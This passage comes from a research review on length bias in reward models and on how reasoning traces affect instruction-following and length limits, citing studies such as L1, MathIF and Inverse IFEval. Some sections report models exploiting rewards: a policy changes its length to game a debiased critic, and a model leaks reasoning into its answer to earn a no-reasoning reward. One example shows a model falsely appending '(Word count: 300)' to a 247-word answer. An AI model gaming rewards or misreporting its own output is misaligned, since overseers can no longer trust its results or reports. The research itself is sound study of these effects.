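*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* includes a more direct test of the labels. The researchers paired answers from a 3B model and a 1.5B model and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO to prefer the larger model's answer. They then had GPT-4o label the same pairs, and it chose the larger model's answer in 80.5% of them. Changing the other 19.5% of the labels was enough to produce the difference of about 200 characters in answer length mentioned earlier.

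GPT-4o's preference for length may not explain the whole difference. Under the simple rule, the chosen answers averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 777, partly because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Training on these pairs may therefore have shortened the model's answers, and training with a judge that had no length bias might have led to somewhat longer answers than training with the rule did.

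The model trained on GPT-4o's labels also had a lower length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 than the other model, which scored 36.1%. The paper attributes this to the benchmark's length correction, but the correction doesn't automatically lower the scores of longer answers, so the added text probably did little to improve the judge's preference for them apart from adding length. On IFEval, the model with longer answers scored slightly higher, at 79.5% against 78.6%, so the extra 200 characters didn't noticeably hurt its ability to follow instructions.

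### Changing the reward

If rewards determine length, changing how a reward depends on length should change the length of the policy's output in a predictable direction. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports a clear example. The researchers scored each response with a frozen critic, a network that estimates how good a response is, then subtracted some or all of a curve describing how scores varied with length. The raw scores favoured short responses.

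Four runs differed only in how much of the curve the researchers subtracted. As the correction became stronger, the change in response length went from −35.2% to −4.2%, +12.8% and +33.6%, a correlation of 0.983. This is strong causal evidence, because the examples and the algorithm stayed the same while the direction of the length change reversed.

The result also suggests that debiasing can fail. A truly length-neutral reward shouldn't have lengthened responses by a third unless longer responses were better, and the paper interprets both the shrinking and the growth as exploitation of the reward. One likely problem is that a correction fitted to one set of responses becomes inaccurate as the policy changes. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) raises a related concern, that correcting one bias shifts training pressure to others.

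Other researchers correct the reward model. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues add training examples that teach it to distinguish people's preferences about content from the length an answer is supposed to have. They report less length bias and better compliance with length instructions. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) uses a different method, which reduced the correlation between reward and length to 0.468, the lowest of the methods compared. That correlation is still substantial, though some of it may exist because longer answers are sometimes better. PPO with the corrected reward models did not reduce the policies' reasoning or knowledge scores.

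Training can also leave the quality score unchanged and add an incentive for brevity. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* divides each reward by a factor that grows with the response's length relative to the group's average. Ordinary GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's responses on Arena-Hard. With the new reward, the average length rose only from 1,171 to 1,178 tokens, while the score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Responses grew and then shrank during training, possibly because the model first found better answers and then removed unnecessary text.

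This kind of adjustment can make training favour the worse answer. Suppose one answer scores 0.80 for quality and has 1,200 tokens, and another scores 0.76 and has 800 tokens. With a typical setting, the method divides the first score by 1.36 and the second by 1.24, giving 0.59 and 0.61, so training discourages the better answer. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* found that such reversals affected about 12% of responses when rewards were finely graded, compared with 0.3% when they were pass or fail.

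Its own method avoids reversals by giving a bonus only to the shorter responses among those the quality score favours. The table compares this method with RL on quality alone. Scores are averages over IFBench and the hard-prompt and creative-writing parts of Arena-Hard's second version.

| | Before RL | RL on quality alone | RL with the brevity bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, tokens | 3,792 | 4,207 | 2,845 |
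| Qwen3-4B, score | 20.5 | 32.0 | 32.3 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, tokens | 6,571 | 7,199 | 4,904 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, score | 43.0 | 60.3 | 60.0 |

Responses were about a quarter shorter than before RL, with nearly all the improvement intact. If the extra length had been mostly useful content, removing it should have lowered the scores. Two older methods that shortened Qwen3-4B's responses by a similar amount kept only about 75% of the improvement, so poorly designed length control can make the removed text look more useful than it was. However, these counts combine the reasoning trace with the visible answer. Much of the reduction may have come from the trace, in which case the table is weak evidence about padding in the text that users read.

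The source of the reward made little difference to output length. Qwen3-4B's outputs grew by 11% with a reward model, 9% with a judge that applied a list of criteria, and 12% with a judge that gave a single score. All three may score longer answers higher, but the similar growth could also come from the training objective or from reasoning that all three rewarded indirectly.

The source of the reward mattered much more for following instructions. RL with the reward model lowered Qwen3-4B's IFBench score from 29.2 to 26.9, while RL with either judge raised it to about 33. Adding the brevity bonus cut the reward-model version's responses on IFBench from 2,834 tokens to 1,432, but its score slipped further, to 26.0. GLM-4.7-Flash's score fell far more, from 53.0 to 40.1 with the reward model and to 39.0 with the bonus. A training run can therefore make a model's responses longer and its instruction-following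 worse without the added length causing the decline. This is also a plausible explanation for RISE-Judge's low IFEval scores.

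## Reasoning under hard length limits

If reasoning makes a model's visible answers longer, the model should exceed length limits more often when it reasons first. The cleanest test compares the same model's answers with and without a reasoning trace.

### One model with reasoning on and off

Senthil Kumar (2026) tested five sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, on IFEval's 541 prompts in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*. Each model answered every prompt twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off. The only difference between the two runs was an empty reasoning block at the start of the reply, which turns reasoning off. Senthil Kumar removed the reasoning trace before scoring, so the results concern only the visible answers.

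The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each model followed every instruction, the percentage that changed from fail to pass or from pass to fail when reasoning was on, and the word count of the visible answers.

| Model | Score, off | Score, on | Fail to pass | Pass to fail | Median words, off → on | Change in mean words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.5 | 59.0 | 8.3 | 11.8 | 153 → 169 | +67 |
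| Qwen3-4B | 73.0 | 70.6 | 5.5 | 7.9 | 172 → 163 | +34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.1 | 73.8 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 173 → 171 | +14 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.5 | 76.0 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 173 → 164 | +11 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.2 | 73.9 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 179 → 172 | +21 |

Reasoning lowered the score at all five model sizes, but never by more than about 3.5 points, and none of the drops is statistically significant by a standard test for paired results. The 14B model's drop amounts to a net loss of three prompts. Senthil Kumar got nearly the same scores with two other random seeds, but this adds little evidence because the models always picked the most probable next token.

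With reasoning on, the mean answer length rose in all five models, but the median fell slightly in four of them. Most answers therefore probably stayed about as long as before, while a minority grew much longer. For the 14B model, the mean rose by 11 words, which adds up to about 6,000 words over the whole test. Two runaway answers with 3,000 extra words each could account for that increase.

Reasoning had a larger effect on which instructions the models followed. Senthil Kumar sorted IFEval's 25 instruction types into three groups. The table shows how many percentage points reasoning added to or subtracted from each group's pass rate. It gives the change for all answers, then for only those cases where the answers with and without reasoning were within 10% of each other in length.

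| Group | Examples | All answers | Similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (5 types) | Number of words, letter frequency, number of placeholders | +5.3 | +4.7 |
| Precision (9 types) | No commas, all lower case, exact closing phrase | −8.5 | −2.3 |
| Neutral (11 types) | Number of sentences, number of paragraphs, JSON format | +0.6 | +1.9 |

Senthil Kumar formed the groups after seeing how Qwen3 did on each type, so the signs in the first two rows aren't independent evidence. Four Hunyuan models from Tencent provide a better test, because the groups were already fixed. Reasoning raised all four models' planning scores by 11 to 20 points and lowered their precision scores by 5 to 10. Three of the four improved overall with reasoning and one stayed level, so Qwen3's small overall drop doesn't generalize, but the split between planning and precision may.

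Reasoning helped, or at least didn't harm, compliance with word counts. It hardly changed compliance with sentence counts, and its effect on paragraph counts varied with model size. This is fairly good evidence that reasoning doesn't generally make models break length limits. However, Senthil Kumar doesn't report minimums and maximums separately, so gains on one could hide losses on the other.

Planning for a length also doesn't guarantee reaching it. When Qwen3-1.7B was asked for two poems with at least 300 words in total, it planned in its reasoning trace to write 150 words for each. It wrote 247 words and added "(Word count: 300)" at the end.

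Length explains much of the loss on precision instructions. When Senthil Kumar kept only pairs of answers within 30% of each other in length, the loss shrank from 8.5 points to 1.6. But failing an instruction can itself change an answer's length. For example, one of the nine precision types requires the model to repeat the request before answering, and omitting the repetition makes the answer shorter. Matching by length discards some of these pairs, so it may overstate how much of the loss length caused.

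A comparison within one model avoids the training differences that complicate comparisons between released models. It's also cleaner than adding a request for step-by-step reasoning to the prompt, which changes the instructions. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) added such a request in *When Thinking Fails* and found lower IFEval scores for 13 of 14 models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%. The failures they read included broken word limits and unrequested explanations.

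Senthil Kumar's comparison of the two Qwen3 modes tests the use of reasoning at answer time. It can't show what SFT on reasoning examples does, because both modes share the same weights. If such training had made Qwen3 wordier, it could have done so in both modes without changing the difference between them.

### What training for reasoning does to instruction-following

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* provides some evidence about training by using IFEval to compare three reasoning models with the Instruct models they were trained from.

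| Reasoning model | Instruct model's score | Reasoning model's score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 90.4 | 78.7 |
| s1-32B | 81.0 | 58.0 |
| OlympicCoder-32B | 80.0 | 57.1 |

These drops of 12 to 23 points are several times larger than any that Senthil Kumar found by turning reasoning on, so the training probably caused most of the decline, although the models differ. The first two models had only SFT on long reasoning, with no reinforcement learning for reasoning, and RISE-Judge-32B's 17-point gap falls within the same range. The paper doesn't specify whether the traces were removed before the answers were checked. Leaving them in would lower the reasoning models' scores.

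The paper also introduces MathIF, a set of 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three added instructions that a program can check. The best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, followed all the instructions on 50.7% of problems. Its rate was 71% on grade-school problems and 20% on competition problems. MathIF is weak evidence about length limits because only one of its 15 instruction types sets a word count.

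In a training experiment, SFT on about 18,000 correct reasoning traces from a larger model cut Qwen2.5-7B's MathIF score from 16.0% to 7.9%, while reinforcement learning without SFT cut it to 10.5%. SFT also lowered the 1.5B model's score more than reinforcement learning did, from 10.0% to 7.9% compared with 9.5%. No run used SFT on other material, such as short solutions to the same problems, so any narrow SFT might have had this effect.

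Compliance on MathIF was lower when traces were longer, but this could be because harder problems produce longer traces. The researchers therefore trained a 1.5B reasoning model with different caps on response length. It scored 19.1% on MathIF with a 1,000-token cap and 14.3% with an 8,000-token cap, a difference of 20 problems out of 420, and scores didn't fall steadily between those caps. The 1,000-token cap reduced accuracy on mathematics benchmarks from 39.8% to 28.7%.

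In their most informative test, they extended the trace and repeated the instructions at its end. Qwen3-32B's compliance rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, while the share of problems it solved fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. If a long trace were harmful in itself, extending it should have reduced compliance. The result fits the paper's suggestion that the instructions lose influence as more text separates them from the answer. In Senthil Kumar's data, the correlation between trace length and success was −0.10 for planning instructions and +0.18 for precision ones, which doesn't show a general penalty for long traces either.

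### When reasoning helps a model override a habit

Reasoning can help when an instruction conflicts with a model's usual style. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei, Miao and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,012 questions in English and Chinese that go against the conventions of SFT data. One asks for ten pieces of advice without paragraphs or lists, and others ask for deliberate spelling mistakes or wrong answers. LLM judges scored the responses because a program can't check most of these requests.

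On the English questions, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 54.2% and the Instruct version 40.3%. For the 30B models, the scores were 49.2% and 30.4%. The reasoning versions were much better at unconventional formatting, where the larger one scored 57.9% and its Instruct counterpart 21.7%. The reasoning and Instruct versions are separately released models, so differences in training may explain some of the gap. However, Doubao-Seed-1.6, a ByteDance model with a switchable reasoning mode, also did better with reasoning on.

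The advantage reversed on questions that contain an error, such as a multiple-choice question with no correct option. The larger reasoning model detected the error in 5.9% of English cases, compared with 34.8% for the Instruct model.

*Inverse IFEval* has no category for length limits, so it doesn't show whether reasoning helps a wordy model keep its answers short. It does weaken the idea that reasoning at answer time only adds to habits from SFT. A model that habitually uses headings and lists may use them less when it can reason about the request first.

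### Three ways to break a limit

A model can break a length limit by writing a visible answer that is too long, by including some of its reasoning in the answer, or by using up its token budget before the answer ends. These failures have different causes, and shortening the reasoning helps with only some of them.

The visible answer can exceed a length limit because models are poor at estimating how much they have written. *LIFEBench* asked models to append a word count to their text. In its examples, models exceeded short limits while underestimating their word counts, and fell short of long targets while overestimating them. Reasoning models adjusted the planned length in their traces, but this didn't work well for long targets. Shortening the trace wouldn't correct the answer's length and might leave the model less room to plan.

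Turning off a model's reasoning trace doesn't always stop it from reasoning in its answer. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), Qwen3-8B averaged 11,394 tokens on AIME 2024 with reasoning on and 4,062 with it off. In one example, the model left the reasoning block empty but wrote "wait" in its visible answer. The paper recommends training on more examples without reasoning, and in a separate phase. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) finds that such changes to training help but don't fully separate the two modes.

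Reinforcement learning can increase this leakage. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model earned a higher reward for answering without a reasoning trace. It got that reward by starting in the no-reasoning format and then reasoning in the answer. In another case, responses without a trace became nearly as long as those with one. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) concludes that much of the improvement from training in no-reasoning mode comes from this leakage. Such training makes visible answers longer because they now contain the reasoning, so they may exceed a user's limit of, for example, 100 words.

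Leakage also complicates Senthil Kumar's comparison. If Qwen3 sometimes reasons in its visible answer when the trace is off, turning the trace on could shorten that answer by moving the reasoning into the trace. This might contribute to the lower medians, although most IFEval prompts require much less reasoning than competition problems.

A word limit usually applies only to the visible answer, but a developer's cap on output tokens also covers the reasoning trace. A model can therefore use up a 1,536-token cap on reasoning before it gives a 50-word answer. In one experiment in *The Copy Ceiling* (2026), 42 of 234 responses under that cap contained no answer because the model was still reasoning when it reached the limit. In an earlier set of runs, 36–50% of responses failed in the same way.

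*The Coupling Tax* (2026) measured the accuracy lost on grade-school mathematics under a 512-token cap. The model was right on 99.0% of the problems it finished and 31.8% of those where the cap cut it off. Some of this gap must come from difficulty, since easy problems need fewer tokens. *Broken Chains* (2026) avoids this confound by comparing truncated reasoning with no reasoning. At half the normal budget, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17% with a truncated chain of thought and 53% without one. But xAI's Grok still scored 80–90% at 30% of the budget, so the damage isn't universal.

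Models can run out of tokens even under a large cap. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), the models had 32,768 tokens and ran out on fewer than 1% of problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, but the reasoning models ran out 7–11% of the time on AIME.

A more direct remedy is to close the trace after a set number of tokens and let the model answer with what remains. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) tried this on programming tasks, where many overlong traces were stuck in loops. Many models benefited, and some, including Qwen3-8B, did better than with unrestricted reasoning. The best cutoff varied by model and task.

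### How much accuracy the extra length buys

Reasoning can be worth the extra tokens on hard problems. In the AIME comparison above, Qwen3-8B solved 63% of the problems with reasoning on and 24% with it off. But this doesn't show that every part of a long trace helps.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, separated the method a model uses from the number of words it takes to carry it out. They had 25 models solve the same mathematics problems many times, then paired solutions from the same model that followed the same plan, where the longer solution had at least 1.5 times as many tokens as the shorter one. An LLM judge confirmed that the plans matched, with the numbers hidden so that it couldn't rely on the results. Wang and Reid then subtracted the accuracy of the shorter solutions from that of the longer ones.

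| Models | Difference on MATH-500 | With a second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Independently trained reasoning models | −0.5 points | −0.7 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill models | +1.9 points | +3.2 points |
| Models without reasoning training | +0.4 points | −2.4 points |

For the independently trained reasoning models, writing out the same plan at greater length did not improve accuracy. Length had seemed to hurt accuracy when the plans were not matched. For Qwen3-4B in reasoning mode, the correlation between the two was −0.25, mainly because models write more when they struggle.

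The DeepSeek models did gain a little, and so did some models without reasoning training on easier problems. To find out why, Wang and Reid had a model label the extra text without telling it which solution was correct. Elaboration and restatement were no more common when the longer solution won than when it lost. In the DeepSeek models, checking a result or substituting it back into the problem was more common when the longer solution won. In a separate experiment, padding a concise solution with fluent text that contained no reasoning changed accuracy little.

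This is strong evidence that wordiness doesn't improve accuracy in mathematics, but it doesn't measure the full value of long reasoning. A trace may be long because the model abandoned a bad plan and found a better one, and Wang and Reid's pairing deliberately excludes that benefit. The result also doesn't extend to explanations for readers, who may need a step spelled out even if the model doesn't.

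### Training a model to reach a target length

If much of a reasoning trace is dispensable, it should be possible to shorten it without much loss, but telling the model to do so isn't enough. *ReasonIF* (2025) gave open reasoning models instructions about the trace itself, including its length, and even the best model followed them less than 25% of the time.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, instead trained a 1.5B reasoning model to control its length. They added "Think for *n* tokens" to each mathematics problem, with *n* between 100 and 4,000, and used reinforcement learning with this reward:

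Reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |target length − actual length|

A correct answer that misses the target length by 1,000 tokens gets a reward of 0.7, while a wrong answer of exactly the target length gets 0. A correct answer therefore gets a higher reward than a wrong one of the target length unless it misses the target by more than about 3,300 tokens. A second version, L1-Max, treats the target as a maximum and rewards correct answers more when they are shorter.

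The first version, L1-Exact, missed its length targets by about 3% on average in mathematics and by 20–40% on other subjects. The 3% understates the typical error because responses that are too long cancel out those that are too short. The root-mean-square error, which avoids this cancellation, was 18.4%. Further training reduced this to 10.0% in mathematics and the average error on general reasoning tasks from 21% to 11%.

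L1-Exact's accuracy was only about 1% below that of a version of the same model trained without length targets, and L1-Max matched that version. Like the L1 models, that version was trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens, whereas the original model was trained with a limit of 24,000. On MathIF's problems without added instructions, the original solved 58.1%, L1-Exact 53.8% and L1-Max 55.5%. Both L1 models scored 19.8% on following MathIF's instructions, compared with 14.5% for the original.

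Training a model to meet a length target works much better than cutting off its reasoning. At budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 scored 20–25 points higher than a method that forces the model to stop. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) later found a similar gap with a different training method. Its trained versions of Qwen3-4B used about 2,000 tokens and scored within 1.4 points of the original model with 8,000. When the original model was capped at 2,048 tokens, it scored 29–30 points lower than the trained versions.

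L1's target covers the trace and the answer together, so it wouldn't ensure that a visible answer stays under 100 words. But later training with a reward for length can largely undo the increase in length caused by SFT on long traces, at least in mathematics. L1 descends from a model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on long reasoning traces, yet with a short target L1-Max averaged 720 tokens on four mathematics benchmarks. A Qwen2.5 model of the same size without reasoning training used slightly more, at 752, and was less accurate, at 41.0% against L1-Max's 46.2%.
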